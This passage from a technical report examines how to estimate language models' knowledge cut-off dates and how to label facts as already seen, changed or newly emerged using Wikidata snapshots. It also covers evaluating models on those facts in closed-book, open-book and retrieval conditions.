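with A(t) = H up to month S and A(t) = L from month B. S is the last month of high accuracy. B, the "FinCut Boundary", is the first month at the low level. A program tries every permitted pair of months, finds the best H and L for each, and keeps the pair with the smallest squared error. Each plateau must last at least two months. They then repeat the fit with a minimum of three months for the low plateau, and S and B may not move by more than one month.

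The last column of the Claude Opus 4.5 table shows this curve. The best fit has S in December 2024 and B in March 2025, with levels of 1.52 and 0.18. Its squared error is 0.14, compared with 0.43 for the single step. Different testers could therefore use the same ten scores to report December as the end of full knowledge, January as the break, or March as the first month with almost no knowledge.

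**Resampling.** Li and colleagues test how much the date depends on the particular questions. They draw a new set of the same size from each month's questions, with some repeated and others left out, and rerun the whole procedure. They do this 1,000 times and report how often the procedure finds a date and the range containing the middle 90% of those dates.

| Model | Reported cut-off | Boundary | Middle 90% of resampled dates |
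|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March–July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026; January 2025 in some domains | March 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 (reliable knowledge) | February 2025 | July 2024–April 2025 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | none found | April 2025 | February–July 2025 |
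| Qwen3.5-122B | none found | December 2025 | February 2025–January 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | none found | no fall found | – |

The GPT-6 Astra result is very clear, with all 1,000 resamples giving a date within a month of June 2026. The Boundary is the first month at the low level, so the fitted curve still shows some knowledge of May, one month after the reported cut-off. This fits OpenAI's disclosure that its web crawling ran to about May 2026.

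The Boundary for Claude Haiku 4.5 is less certain. Accuracy fell from 37.0% for January 2025 to 27.2% for February, which puts the Boundary in the same month as Anthropic's reliable-knowledge date. But with 200 questions a month, each percentage has a standard error of about three points, and the January figure is only 12 points above 25%. Only 46% of the resamples reproduced the February date, and about one in ten gave no date. The agreement with Anthropic's date is also not quite exact, since that date is the last month of reliable knowledge and the Boundary is the first month at the low level.

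Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, showed no significant decline between January 2023 and March 2026. Its knowledge probably covered too few of these facts for a decline to be detectable, so the result doesn't show that its knowledge has no end. Size may also matter among larger models. The 122-billion- and 397-billion-weight versions of Qwen3.5 came out eight days apart, yet their Boundaries differ by eight months. Their resampled ranges overlap, so the difference may well be noise. Pęzik and colleagues found a similar difference in Google's Gemma 3 family, where the main fall came in January 2024 for the smallest model they tested and in May 2024 for the largest, although both have the same reported cut-off.

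Accuracy could also fall because later questions are harder. To check this, Li and colleagues gave the same questions to four Qwen2.5 models released before the months the questions cover. Between the first and last four months of GPT-6 Astra's window, accuracy fell by 3.9 points on average for these older models and by 50.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Questions becoming harder to guess therefore can't alone explain GPT-6 Astra's drop. The comparison can't show whether the later facts were more obscure, because the older models had no chance to learn any of them.

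The date also depends on the subject. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the Boundary was March 2026 for market movements, June for industries and August or later for economic policy, while individual assets showed no fall. The overall date of June combines these results.

### Recall of how the market moved

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) mainly studies how dates in a prompt affect a model's economic forecasts, so it measures only how far each model's memory of the relevant outcomes extends. For each month, Jia gives the model only the date and asks which way the market went, repeating the question 20 times with some randomness in the replies. The effective cut-off is the last month for which the model offers a remembered outcome in more than 10% of its replies, meaning at least three of the 20.

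A model that always guesses would never fall below the threshold. Jia therefore also checks whether the remembered directions are correct more often than chance before the cut-off. Three small Llama models failed this check, with 43–50% correct, so Jia assigned them no cut-off date.

The other twelve models had effective cut-offs between December 2023 and October 2025. Seven of them also have a reported cut-off. The effective cut-off was earlier than the reported date for five models, the same for one and a month later for one. The largest gaps were for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, whose effective cut-offs were eight and seven months before their reported cut-off of January 2025. GPT-5.5's was six months earlier than reported, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was four months earlier.

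The 0.1 threshold is a convention. When Jia varied it from 0.05 to 0.2, nine of the twelve dates moved by at most a month, but the date for Kimi-K2.6 moved by up to nine months. Changing the amount of randomness in the replies moved another model's date by four months. The numerical precision of the weights mattered less, as three versions of one Qwen model with differently rounded weights had dates within a month of each other.

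### Why the dates disagree

Of the five models with a reported date, Li and colleagues found that three had a Boundary in the reported month and two, both from OpenAI, had a later one. Jia found mostly earlier dates. Several differences between the studies tend to make Jia's dates earlier.

The definitions alone put the FinCut Boundary about a month later than Jia's cut-off. If a model's knowledge drops from high to almost nothing between January and February, the boundary is February and the cut-off is January.

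Caution probably accounts for more. Jia adapted his question from an earlier study that offered "unknown" as an answer. A model that is unsure about the last few months before its cut-off can decline to answer, which moves the measured date earlier. Li and colleagues make the model choose an answer, so even faint knowledge raises accuracy above the low level. The results for GPT-6 Astra show how large this effect can be.

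The questions also differ in subject. Jia asks about one outcome per month, which becomes public only after the date in question, so the cut-off dates he estimates should be somewhat early. For example, a model's training data can include a new interest rate but not how the market moved afterwards. Li and colleagues ask 200 questions about separate facts, many of which appeared in print immediately.

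The two studies tested almost entirely different models, so part of the contrast may come from how carefully each developer chose its reported date. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both. Jia estimates its cut-off as October 2024, and Li and colleagues estimate February 2025. The two estimates are consistent, because October 2024 lies well inside the resampled range of July 2024 to April 2025.

Pęzik and colleagues, using news questions, and Jia, using market outcomes, both put the end of Gemini 2.5 Flash's knowledge in June 2024. Their agreement is good evidence that the model stops answering at that point, but weaker evidence that its training text ends there, because the news test explicitly allowed the model to decline, and it declined 99% of the questions after that date.

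### Choosing a method and a margin

The best method depends on which mistake would do more damage. A tester who wants newly emerged facts has to be sure that the model has not seen them. A forced-choice test is safer for this purpose because it detects knowledge that open answers would miss. A tester who wants already-seen facts has to be sure that the model had a good chance to learn them. The relevant date is then the end of the high plateau, and a test with open answers is useful because it shows which answers the model actually gives.

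The questions should match the subject and language of the planned test. A cut-off date estimated from financial questions is weak evidence of where a model's knowledge of football or medicine ends, and even within finance Claude Haiku 5.5's dates differ by five months or more. If a tester has to write new questions, a few dozen for each month covered will locate the fall in a strong model's accuracy, though even 200 may not be enough for a weak model.

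Plotting the monthly scores before fitting anything also helps, and the plot should always include the refusal rate. PELT suits an abrupt fall or a first look at a long series, while the plateau-and-slope curve suits a gradual fall. A threshold on recall is quick and easy to apply, but the tester should report how far the date moves when the threshold changes.

No single date should then serve as the border between "before" and "after". A safer rule uses two dates and drops everything in between:

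- Count a fact as already seen only if its answer settled before the earliest plausible start of the decline.
- Count a fact as changed or newly emerged only if the change or event came after the latest of the reported cut-off, the training-data date and the upper end of the measured range.

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the lower date should be no later than July 2024, where the resampled range begins. The upper date is July 2025, Anthropic's training-data date, although the measured range ends in April 2025. This discards about a year of facts, but a tester can usually find enough facts from outside that period. For GPT-6 Astra, the measured range ends in June 2026, but OpenAI collected some data as late as August, so new facts should date from September 2026 or later.

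When the procedure finds no fall, as with Qwen3.5-4B, the tester has no measured date to put a margin around. The date measured for a larger model in the same family is a poor substitute, because the Qwen3.5 dates differ so much. The release date of the exact version tested is still a safe upper limit, but the lower limit has to be a cautious guess, preferably several years earlier.

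## Sorting facts by comparing dated records

After choosing a cut-off date, a tester labels a fact by finding its correct answer on that date and its correct answer now. Doing this for thousands of facts is only practical with a source that keeps its old versions. Most test builders use Wikidata, which volunteers and bots edit several hundred times a minute and whose revision history goes back to 2012.

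### Triples and their dates

Wikidata stores a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Elizabeth II, position held, Head of the Commonwealth). The subject and relation form a question, and the object is the answer. Editors can attach details called qualifiers. The most useful here are the start time and end time. Elizabeth II's headship has a start time of 6 February 1952 and an end time of 8 September 2022. A population figure usually has a single date instead, called its "point in time".

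Many statements have no dates, and *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) shows that this can mean several things. The location of the 1969 Woodstock festival can never change. The Eiffel Tower has so far always had the same number of floors. The Aletsch Glacier's thickness of 900 metres is only its current value. A program that treats every undated statement as permanent will label the glacier's thickness as already seen, even if the ice has since thinned.

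Each edit also has its own date, separate from the dates of the fact. If an editor adds in 2026 that someone took office in 2019, the edit is from 2026 but the start time is 2019. A test builder can compare two snapshots to find what editors changed between them, or read the start times in a single snapshot to find when the facts began, though the two methods produce different errors.

### What a raw comparison finds

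Most differences between two snapshots don't reflect any change in the world. *MQuAKE* (2023), a test of methods for editing a model's knowledge, compared Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023 and found that the differences came mostly from editors reorganising the data. For example, they had reclassified the *Encyclopédie* from "encyclopedia" to "written work". *MQuAKE* therefore used six hand-picked relations, such as head of government, where a difference probably meant a real change.

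In *TemporalWiki*, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2022) instead filtered the facts automatically. They counted 1,209,272 triples that were new or different between August and September 2021. They kept a triple only if the subject's Wikipedia article had also changed that month and its text contained the object, which left 2,329. Further filters, such as a limit on the length of answers, reduced this to 1,776. Many of the discarded triples were probably true, but nothing in Wikipedia confirmed that they had only recently become true.

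In *WiDiff*, Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2026) extracted the changes from all 2.3 billion Wikidata revisions up to June 2025. They note that an edit can reflect a real event, a correction, vandalism or a disagreement between editors. Editors can mark a value as deprecated, meaning that it should no longer be used, and record why, but they had given a reason for only 35% of the deprecated values in the data analysed. A program often can't tell from the database alone whether an old value was once true or always wrong.

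### EvoWiki's three snapshots

For EvoWiki, Tang and colleagues used snapshots of both Wikidata and Wikipedia from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024. The first stands for a time when models had long since learned the facts, the second for the cut-off and the third for the present. The labelling has four steps:

1. Match each triple across the three Wikidata snapshots by its identifier.
2. Label it "stable" if it is the same in all three, and "evolved" if it had changed by the second or third.
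3. Label it "uncharted" if it appears only in the third.
4. Check the label against Wikipedia. All three copies of the page must mention a stable fact. For an evolved fact, the old page must mention the old answer, and the new answer may appear only from the snapshot in which the change occurred. Only the May 2024 copy may mention an uncharted fact.

A "mention" means that the object's name appears on the subject's page, or the subject's name on the object's page. Requiring a mention removes many errors, but the test is loose because a footballer's page may name a club only because he once scored against it. Tang and colleagues also kept only facts about people and, where a fact had several objects, only the objects that Wikipedia mentioned.

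The result was 3,819 stable, 3,491 evolved and 2,954 uncharted questions, some of which chain two or three facts together. Facts that first appeared between September 2021 and January 2024 get no label, because they are too new to count as stable and too old to count as uncharted.

Four researchers then checked 180 questions, marking each from 1 to 3 for fluency, answerability and the accuracy of the answer. For questions about a single fact, accuracy averaged 97.9% for stable facts, 93.3% for evolved and 91.7% for uncharted. These figures are consistent with a scale on which the lowest mark counts as 33%, so they are less impressive than they look. On that scale, 91.7% means 60 to 70 of the 80 marks for uncharted answers were the highest possible. The checkers blamed most of the errors on Wikidata. They judged only the questions and answers, so the check gives little evidence about whether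 a fact belonged in its class.

### Changes from before the cut-off

EvoWiki's "evolved" class is broader than its name suggests. Tang and colleagues define an evolved fact as one established before the first snapshot that changed between "cutoff-time (or init-time)" and the present, where "init-time" is September 2021. Under the option in brackets, a fact that changed in 2022 and has stayed the same since counts as evolved, even though it is an already-seen fact for a model with a cut-off of January 2024.

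Most facts in the evolved class could easily have changed before the cut-off. The first and second snapshots are 28 months apart, while the second and third are only four months apart. If facts changed at a steady rate, seven eighths of the class would have changed before the cut-off. This is only a rough estimate, because Tang and colleagues give no breakdown and the Wikipedia check may have removed more facts from one period than the other.

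The broad rule suits a model whose knowledge ends in September 2021, such as GPT-3.5, one of the models Tang and colleagues used to choose their dates. For a newer model, the rule mixes changes the model had a chance to learn with changes it could not have seen, so a single score for the class is hard to interpret. Comparisons with the uncharted class are also uneven, because uncharted facts had to be absent from the January 2024 snapshot.

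Comparing only the second and third snapshots when looking for changes would fix the problem. If facts changed at a steady rate, this would keep roughly 440 of the 3,491 questions. Taking the third snapshot later would restore the original number.

### Ordering claims by start time

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AntiLeakBench*, needed questions whose answers could not have been in a model's training text. Their program takes a single Wikidata snapshot, from 5 August 2024, groups all claims with the same subject and relation, sorts them by start time and looks for a new object after the model's cut-off. For Lionel Messi and "member of sports team", Inter Miami follows Paris Saint-Germain, so Inter Miami is new knowledge for a model with a cut-off before that move. *AKEW* (2024), another test of knowledge editing, had used nearly the same rule on a snapshot from September 2023.

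A player can also leave a club and return, so Wu and colleagues check that the new object differs from the old one. This excludes answers that revert, such as the US presidency between 2019 and 2026.

For each change, they also look for a Wikipedia revision made after the start time whose summary contains both the subject and the object. That passage can serve in an open-book test. Three graduate students checked 100 single-fact questions and 100 chained ones, and judged about 97% of the answers in each group correct.

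Reading start times avoids EvoWiki's main difficulty. A change from 2022 has a start time in 2022 no matter when an editor entered it, so it cannot be mistaken for a change from 2024. But the method misses facts without a start time, and it finds only changed facts, with no class for things that did not exist before.

### Combining the two methods

Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2024), in *WikiFactDiff*, compared snapshots from 4 January 2021 and 27 February 2023 and then used the dates inside them to interpret each difference. They chose the first date so that new facts would be too recent for the Pile, the training text of Pythia and similar models. If T₁ and T₂ are the dates of the snapshots, the main rules for a dated triple are:

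- **static** if it began before T₁ and had not ended by T₂;
- **obsolete** if it began before T₁ and ended between T₁ and T₂;
- **new** if it began between T₁ and T₂ and had not ended by T₂;
- **ignore** if it both began and ended between T₁ and T₂.

Among Cristiano Ronaldo's teams, Portugal is "static", Juventus is "obsolete" and Al-Nassr is "new". His second spell at Manchester United began and ended between the snapshots, so it is labelled "ignore". A triple that fits no rule is "unknown", and one unknown triple means that every triple with the same subject and relation is discarded.

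An entity such as ChatGPT counts as new only if its creation date is after T₁, because an older entity may have been missing from the earlier snapshot. Ammar Khodja and colleagues also removed map coordinates, because small rounding differences had looked like changes.

The final dataset has 327,688 updates. In 32,875 of them, one answer replaced another, so these are changed facts. Another 132,857 concern new entities and are newly emerged facts. In 2,798, the old answers ended and nothing replaced them, a case that none of the three labels covers.

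The largest group, 155,105 updates, adds a relation to an entity that already existed. Some of these facts are new, such as a date of death, but others may only be newly recorded, such as the first population figure, from 2022, for a village that had inhabitants long before. Ammar Khodja and colleagues warn that they cannot guarantee that the facts in this group are new, so almost half the dataset needs another check before it is used to test newly emerged facts. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) also separates added triples from updated ones, and a tester should treat its added triples with the same caution.

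### Six facts and two cut-offs

The table applies the rules to six questions. The EvoWiki column assumes snapshots from September 2021, January 2024 and June 2026 and leaves out the Wikipedia check. The last two columns use the definitions from the start of this report, with June 2026 as the present.

| Question | Answer and when it changed | EvoWiki's rule, cut-off January 2024 | Label if c = January 2024 | Label if c = January 2026 |
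|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was Albert Einstein born? | 14 March 1879 | stable | already seen | already seen |
| Which club does Lionel Messi play for? | Paris Saint-Germain; Inter Miami from July 2023 | evolved | already seen | already seen |
| Who is the president of Finland? | Sauli Niinistö; Alexander Stubb from March 2024 | evolved | changed | already seen |
| When did Pope Francis die? | no answer until 21 April 2025 | uncharted | newly emerged | already seen |
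| Is Anne Hidalgo mayor of Paris? | yes; no from 28 March 2026 | evolved | changed | changed |
| When did Tony Hoare die? | no answer until 5 March 2026 | uncharted | newly emerged | newly emerged |

The dates for Hidalgo and for Hoare, a British computer scientist, come from *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026). To test whether models with web search notice recent events, they collected 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026. The period starts in February because the latest reported cut-off among their models was January 2026, for Claude Opus 4.7.

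In Messi's row, EvoWiki's broad rule labels his new club "evolved" based on the September 2021 snapshot, even though he moved six months before the first cut-off and a model could have learned the change.

Moving the cut-off to January 2026 turns Finland's president and the pope's death into already-seen facts. But if a tester replaced only EvoWiki's middle snapshot, the pope's death would drop out of the dataset, and the facts about Messi and Stubb would both remain "evolved" because their answers have changed since September 2021. A tester who updates EvoWiki for a newer model therefore has to move the first snapshot as well, or use start times.

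A fact can also go from newly emerged to changed. If a club founded in 2025 replaced its coach in March 2026, the question of who coaches it would have had no answer at the first cut-off, and the answer at the second would have been the previous coach.

The same event can produce a newly emerged fact or a changed one, depending on how the question is worded. The answer to "When did Tony Hoare die?" is a newly emerged fact, while the answer to "Is Tony Hoare alive?" is a changed one, since it went from yes to no. Only the second question has an old answer for a model to repeat.

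### Old facts and late records

Suppose a minor politician married in 1998 and nobody entered the marriage in Wikidata until 2024. A comparison of snapshots will label the marriage as newly emerged. EvoWiki's Wikipedia check catches the error if the politician's page already mentioned the wedding, but not if the page omitted it too. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) lists such gaps as a separate category, in which Wikidata has both entities and the relation but no statement connecting them.

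One sign of this fault is a correct closed-book answer to a supposedly new question. The two models that Tang and colleagues tested got about 10% of the simple uncharted questions right, and late records may explain some of those answers. But Tang and colleagues also found that models struggle with late additions even when the facts are old, presumably because editors tend to add obscure facts last. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a set of facts is new. It is safer to look for a date in the triple or the supporting passage and discard the fact if the date is too early.

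Shorter delays cause a similar error near the cut-off. If a minister resigned in December 2023 and an editor recorded it in February 2024, a January snapshot still has the old name. The comparison then labels the fact as changed, even though the model may have read about the resignation in December. Correct answers to questions whose start times precede the cut-off reveal this error.

Delays in recording recent changes make the answer key out of date. A fact that changed last week is still sorted as already seen if the final snapshot doesn't include the change, and a model with web search is then marked wrong for giving the right answer. A simple precaution is to wait a month or two after the last event of interest before taking the final snapshot.

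The Wikipedia and Wikidata snapshots should also come from the same date, because two records can disagree even if each was correct when it was written. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies* gives the example of the television series *Designated Survivor*. A table from when the series seemed to be over gives its finale as 16 May 2018, while Wikidata gives 7 June 2019 because the series later returned for a third season.

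### Corrections that look like changes

An edit that corrects a mistake can look the same as an edit that reports news. For EvolvingQA, Kim and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to skip any pair of old and new passages that had no factual update. This removes changes of style but not corrections. The example in their prompt is a sentence about how large Alaska would be as an independent country, which an editor changed from 16th in the world to 17th between February and March 2023. Alaska's size did not change in that month, so the editor was probably correcting an error or using a different list.

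In this case, a model that answers "16th" appears outdated but has actually learned a mistake. The easiest way to spot this problem is to read a sample of the old answers and check when each was true. If an old answer was never true, the fact should not be classed as changed. Choosing relations such as head of government or head coach also helps, because their objects seldom differ between records for any reason other than a real change.

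### Events that people can see coming

A fact's start time is when it takes effect, but people often know about the fact earlier. Josh Shapiro won the election for governor of Pennsylvania in November 2022, two months before he took office. Sorting by start time makes his governorship a changed fact for a model whose training text ends in December 2022, even though that text would contain weeks of reports about the governor-elect.

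Hidalgo's departure was foreseeable for much longer. She announced in November 2024 that she would not stand again, and the date of the election was public. A model with a cut-off of January 2026 could work out that she had left if the prompt gave a date in the summer of 2026. Who succeeded her is a better question, since nobody knew the winner in January. A model could still guess from the list of candidates, though. Phukan and colleagues similarly suggest that a model trained on reports of someone's failing health may be more inclined to check whether the person is still alive.

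Models tend to answer correctly about foreseeable events just after the cut-off, and less often about later ones. This pattern is hard to distinguish from that of a cut-off slightly later than the tester believed. Testers can help separate the two by comparing answers about elections and scheduled handovers with answers about sudden events, such as accidents and unexpected resignations. If the model is correct only about the scheduled events, it more likely predicted them than saw records of them.

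### Changes too recent to have been learned

A change from a month before the cut-off formally counts as already seen, but the training text contains little about the last months before the cut-off. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is why some models' scores fell before their reported cut-offs.

A model's outdated answers may cluster around changes from the last few months before the cut-off. If a tester leaves those facts in the test, the model will seem worse at recalling facts than it is. If outdated answers are just as common for changes from several years earlier, the model really is bad at recalling such facts, or old text dominates its training data.

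### Questions with several right answers

The definitions assume that a question has one correct answer at a time, which is true for heads of state but often not for occupations. One example that Tang and colleagues gave their checkers is a question about the occupation of Ashley Neal, a former footballer. The latest answer is "driving instructor" and "YouTuber", and "association football player" counts only as an older answer. Wikipedia still introduces him as a former professional footballer, so answering "footballer" is at most a debatable mistake.

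Sorting by start time can create false changes in the same way. The rule, as Wu and colleagues describe it, does not require the earlier claim to have ended. If a player joins his national team for the first time after the cut-off, the national team becomes the new answer to "What sports team is he a member of?", even though he still plays for his club.

One of their published examples has this problem too. The question is what position Leo Docherty holds, and the only accepted answer is Minister of State for the Armed Forces, a post he took up in March 2024. He was a member of parliament at the time, so "MP" would also have been correct. The accepted answer was also out of date before anyone asked the question. By the date of the Wikidata snapshot he held neither position, because he had lost his seat and his party had lost power in the July election. The question still works as a reading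 test, because the supplied passage describes him as the minister.

If a model's "wrong" answers often match other values in the same group of triples, the questions probably allow several answers. WikiFactDiff handles this by labelling each triple separately, so a new member can join a team without making the existing members obsolete. A simpler test only needs to use relations that allow one value at a time and require that the old claim has ended and the new one has not.

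### A buffer around the date

Many of these errors involve facts close to the cut-off, so it is worth leaving a gap on either side of it. The two-date rule already leaves a gap to allow for uncertainty about the model's cut-off. The gap should also allow for the weeks or months that news of a change takes to spread.

For each change, the tester should find two dates. The first is when the new answer became public or easy to predict, and the second is when it had taken effect and was widely reported. A fact counts as already seen only if its second date falls before the gap, and as changed or newly emerged only if its first date falls after the gap. The tester should drop other facts, including those with missing dates or conflicting sources.

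Shapiro's first date is November 2022, when he won the election, and his second might be March or April 2023, when pages about the state had been updated. Hidalgo's departure has a first date of November 2024, so it is a poor test of new knowledge for a model with a cut-off of January 2026. Hoare's death has a first date in March 2026 and clearly qualifies as one because that is after the cut-off.

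Finding the date a fact first became known takes more work than reading its start time. News archives help, and Wikidata's edit history gives a latest possible date, because a fact must have been known by the time an editor entered it. For large datasets, a fixed margin is a reasonable substitute. Three months on each side would cover most handovers after elections, but not departures announced a year ahead, so a tester might exclude scheduled changes.

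A last check is to ask the model. Phukan and colleagues turned off web search, asked each question three times and kept it only if the model relied on the old fact every time. This removes events that the model has already learned or guessed, regardless of how the records label them. The check suits their purpose of testing whether a model looks for changes it doesn't know about. It would invalidate a measurement of stored knowledge, because the model's score without search on the remaining questions is zero by design. For that measurement, the tester should label the questions from the records before seeing the model's answers and not change the labels afterwards.

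## Testing how well a model uses each kind of fact

After sorting the facts, a tester measures how well a model uses them, testing each kind separately because a single accuracy score mixes several abilities. Suppose a model with a cut-off of January 2024 is asked who is president of Finland. Its stored answer is Sauli Niinistö, because Alexander Stubb took over from him in March 2024. A system with search has to find a page that names Stubb, and the model then has to pick his name out of the text and use it in place of the one it learned. The model can give Albert Einstein's date of birth from memory.

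A test has to separate recalling an answer, reading it in a supplied passage, finding the passage, and overriding a stored answer. Using three test conditions with three kinds of fact roughly separates these abilities. A closed-book test on already-seen facts measures recall. An open-book test on newly emerged facts measures reading, because the model can do little but guess without the supplied passage. The drop in score from open-book to retrieval, where the model has to find the passage itself, measures how much that added step hurts performance. Only changed facts also require overriding a stored answer, so if a model does worse on them than on newly emerged facts of similar difficulty, the old answer is probably interfering.

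### Why one kind of fact is not enough

A retrieval system tested only on already-seen facts can score well without using the passages it retrieves. If the model can recall 60% of the answers, it will score 60% even if it ignores every passage. *LiveSearchBench* gives evidence of this from six standard question sets, including Natural Questions. It compared one attempt with search against several attempts without search, which counted as a success if any attempt was right. With enough attempts, the models without search often matched or beat those with it. This comparison favors the models without search, since a real user would not know which attempt to trust, but it shows that many of the answers were already in the weights.

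*LiveSearchBench* also compares two sets of 300 questions, built by the same method from Wikidata changes in late 2021 and in mid-2025. Averaged over three levels of difficulty, Qwen2.5-14B answered 20.9% of the 2021 questions correctly from memory and 52.8% with standard retrieval. On the 2025 questions it scored 7.0% and 26.6%. Retrieval multiplied the newer score by 3.8 and the older one by 2.5, but it added more points to the older score (32 against 20). New facts seem to be harder to find as well as harder to recall, perhaps because they often concern rare subjects that search indexes barely cover. The paper notes that some of the gap between the two sets may come from accidental differences in difficulty.

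Testing only on newly emerged facts has a different weakness. A model has no earlier answer to questions about these facts, so it will do well if it just copies from the passage. Its score doesn't show whether it would replace an outdated answer with the one in the passage, such as Niinistö with Stubb as president of Finland.

### EvoWiki's experiment

Tang and colleagues tested all three kinds of fact in all three conditions, using two small open-weight models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In the closed-book condition, they asked the models for the most recent answer in a word or short phrase. In the open-book condition, they added a short Wikipedia passage to the prompt.

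For retrieval, they split about 15,000 Wikipedia pages into chunks of 256 tokens and put the 15 best matches in the prompt. They compared two search methods, BM25 and Contriever. BM25 ranks chunks by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Contriever turns the question and each chunk into lists of numbers and ranks chunks by how closely the lists match, so it can find a passage that uses different words from the question. The search was easier than a real one because the pages were chosen for containing the answers.

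Tang and colleagues scored changed facts twice, first accepting only the latest answer, then outdated ones too. Subtracting the first score from the second gives the share of questions that the model answered with an outdated fact. The table shows Llama's results on questions about a single fact, in per cent.

| Condition | Already seen ("stable") | Changed ("evolved"): current answer | Changed: current or outdated | Changed: outdated | Newly emerged ("uncharted") |
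|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 31.61 | 6.96 | 24.61 | 17.65 | 10.84 |
| Retrieval with BM25 | 59.41 | 36.13 | 53.78 | 17.65 | 44.93 |
| Retrieval with Contriever | 77.90 | 48.99 | 72.70 | 23.71 | 72.69 |
| Open-book | 86.87 | 75.24 | 83.47 | 8.23 | 83.52 |

Changed facts have the lowest score in every condition. With Contriever, they score almost 24 points lower than newly emerged facts, although both kinds are new to the model.

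Llama's two scores become almost identical if outdated answers count as correct (72.70% and 72.69% with Contriever, 83.47% and 83.52% open-book). Llama therefore found and extracted a relevant answer about equally often for both kinds of fact, and it scored lower on changed facts only because some of its answers were outdated. Mistral's scores are also within about two points of each other when outdated answers count as correct.

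The same subtraction shows how much the search itself lowers scores. Moving from the open-book passage to Contriever lowered the score by 10.8 points on newly emerged facts, 9.0 on already-seen facts and 26.3 on changed facts. Of the 26.3 points, 10.8 came from more answers that matched neither version, about the same loss as for the other kinds of fact, and 15.5 came from more outdated answers. These are differences between averages, so they don't show what happened to individual questions.

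### Why retrieval raises the outdated share

Retrieval with Contriever raised the share of outdated answers from 17.65% to 23.71%, which is surprising because people add retrieval to a model largely to get rid of such answers. Whether this is a deterioration depends on the denominator used to calculate the share.

| Llama's outdated answers as a share of | Closed-book | Contriever | Open-book |
|---|---|---|---|
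| all questions about changed facts | 17.7% | 23.7% | 8.2% |
| all answers not scored as current | 19.0% | 46.5% | 33.2% |
| all answers that were correct at some date | 71.7% | 32.6% | 9.9% |

Without documents, about three quarters of Llama's replies on changed facts matched neither the old answer nor the new one. Retrieving documents with Contriever cut this share to 27%. Most of the difference went to current answers, but outdated answers also increased. Among replies that matched either answer, a much larger share were current with retrieval than without it.

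The additional outdated answers probably come from the retrieved text. A footballer's page names his former and present clubs, and 15 chunks can include several of them. When the prompt held only a short passage with the current answer, the outdated share fell to 8.23%, less than half the closed-book figure. This suggests that competing text did more harm than memory. However, Tang and colleagues did not report how often the chunks contained the old answer, and a loosely related chunk might also help a model recall what it learned in training. Some of the "outdated" answers, such as the one about Ashley Neal's occupation, are also arguably still true.

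Adding 370,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia articles to the collection lowered Contriever's score for current answers to 44.28%, because the right page became harder to find. The share of outdated answers did not change, presumably because the added articles were about other subjects.

Asking the model to check its own answers lowered its scores. When Llama reviewed its open-book answers from memory, its score fell from 75.24% to 53.78% on changed facts, and from 86.87% to 64.84% even on already-seen facts. Reviewing the Contriever answers against the same chunks lowered the score on changed facts slightly, to 46.52%.

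### Low scores on old facts, and correct answers about new ones

Llama missed more than two thirds of the already-seen facts, partly because small models often fail to learn facts that few documents mention, as the nanochat study found. *LMEnt* (2025) tested this by training models of different sizes on the same text. It reports that larger models were better at recalling facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 chunks of training text, but size made little difference for rarer facts.

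Tang and colleagues also required an exact match. A model given a passage can copy the expected wording, but a model working from memory may phrase a correct answer differently and be marked wrong. Even open-book, Llama missed 13% of the already-seen facts, so a closed-book score of 100% was never realistic. Dividing its closed-book score of 31.61% by its open-book score of 86.87% gives about 36%, a rough estimate of its recall on questions it could answer if given the fact.

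The 10.84% closed-book score on newly emerged facts looks stranger, because it should be zero if the facts are really new. Some answers are easy to guess, such as a nationality or a common occupation. Some of the facts may also be old ones that were recorded late, which *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* (2022) calls "delayed completions". Mistral's cut-off date is also uncertain, because its developer didn't publish one.

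A model can get a respectable score by guessing. *MedKIT* (2026) tested five models on medical evidence from after 2025, using questions with three possible verdicts. Average accuracy on its three types of closed question was 35%, 41% and 40%, close to the 33% expected from random guessing. The study therefore reports each model's improvement over its own starting score. Guesses can also succeed on open questions. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on facts that changed after February 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 103 answers without search, and 24 were correct.

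Llama's closed-book score on changed facts is lower still, at 6.96%. Stored answers can lower this score, because a model that has stored the old club will give it instead of a guess that might have been right. The score also partly reflects changes from before the cut-off, which EvoWiki's broad rule includes.

### Chained questions and popular subjects

Some of EvoWiki's questions are "multi-hop", meaning that they chain two or three facts together. One example in its instructions asks which state preceded the country of which Ksenija Zadorina is a citizen. The model has to work out that she is Russian before it can answer "the Soviet Union". Llama's scores, in per cent, were:

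| Condition | Already seen | Changed | Newly emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 22.17 | 13.99 | 17.90 |
| Retrieval with Contriever | 19.37 | 17.85 | 21.42 |
| Open-book | 56.40 | 60.30 | 51.32 |

Retrieval barely helped with these questions and lowered the score on already-seen facts. The questions don't name the middle link (Russia, in the example), so a search on their wording tends to return pages that cover only half of the chain. Irrelevant text can then displace knowledge the model already has. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes earlier work in which six models abandoned a correct stored answer in over 60% of cases when the prompt contained a passage, whether or not the passage was relevant.

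Llama's closed-book score on changed facts was twice as high for chained questions as for single ones. Chains often seem to end in a common answer such as a country, which is easier to guess than a footballer's new club. Averaging the two types of question would hide the difference.

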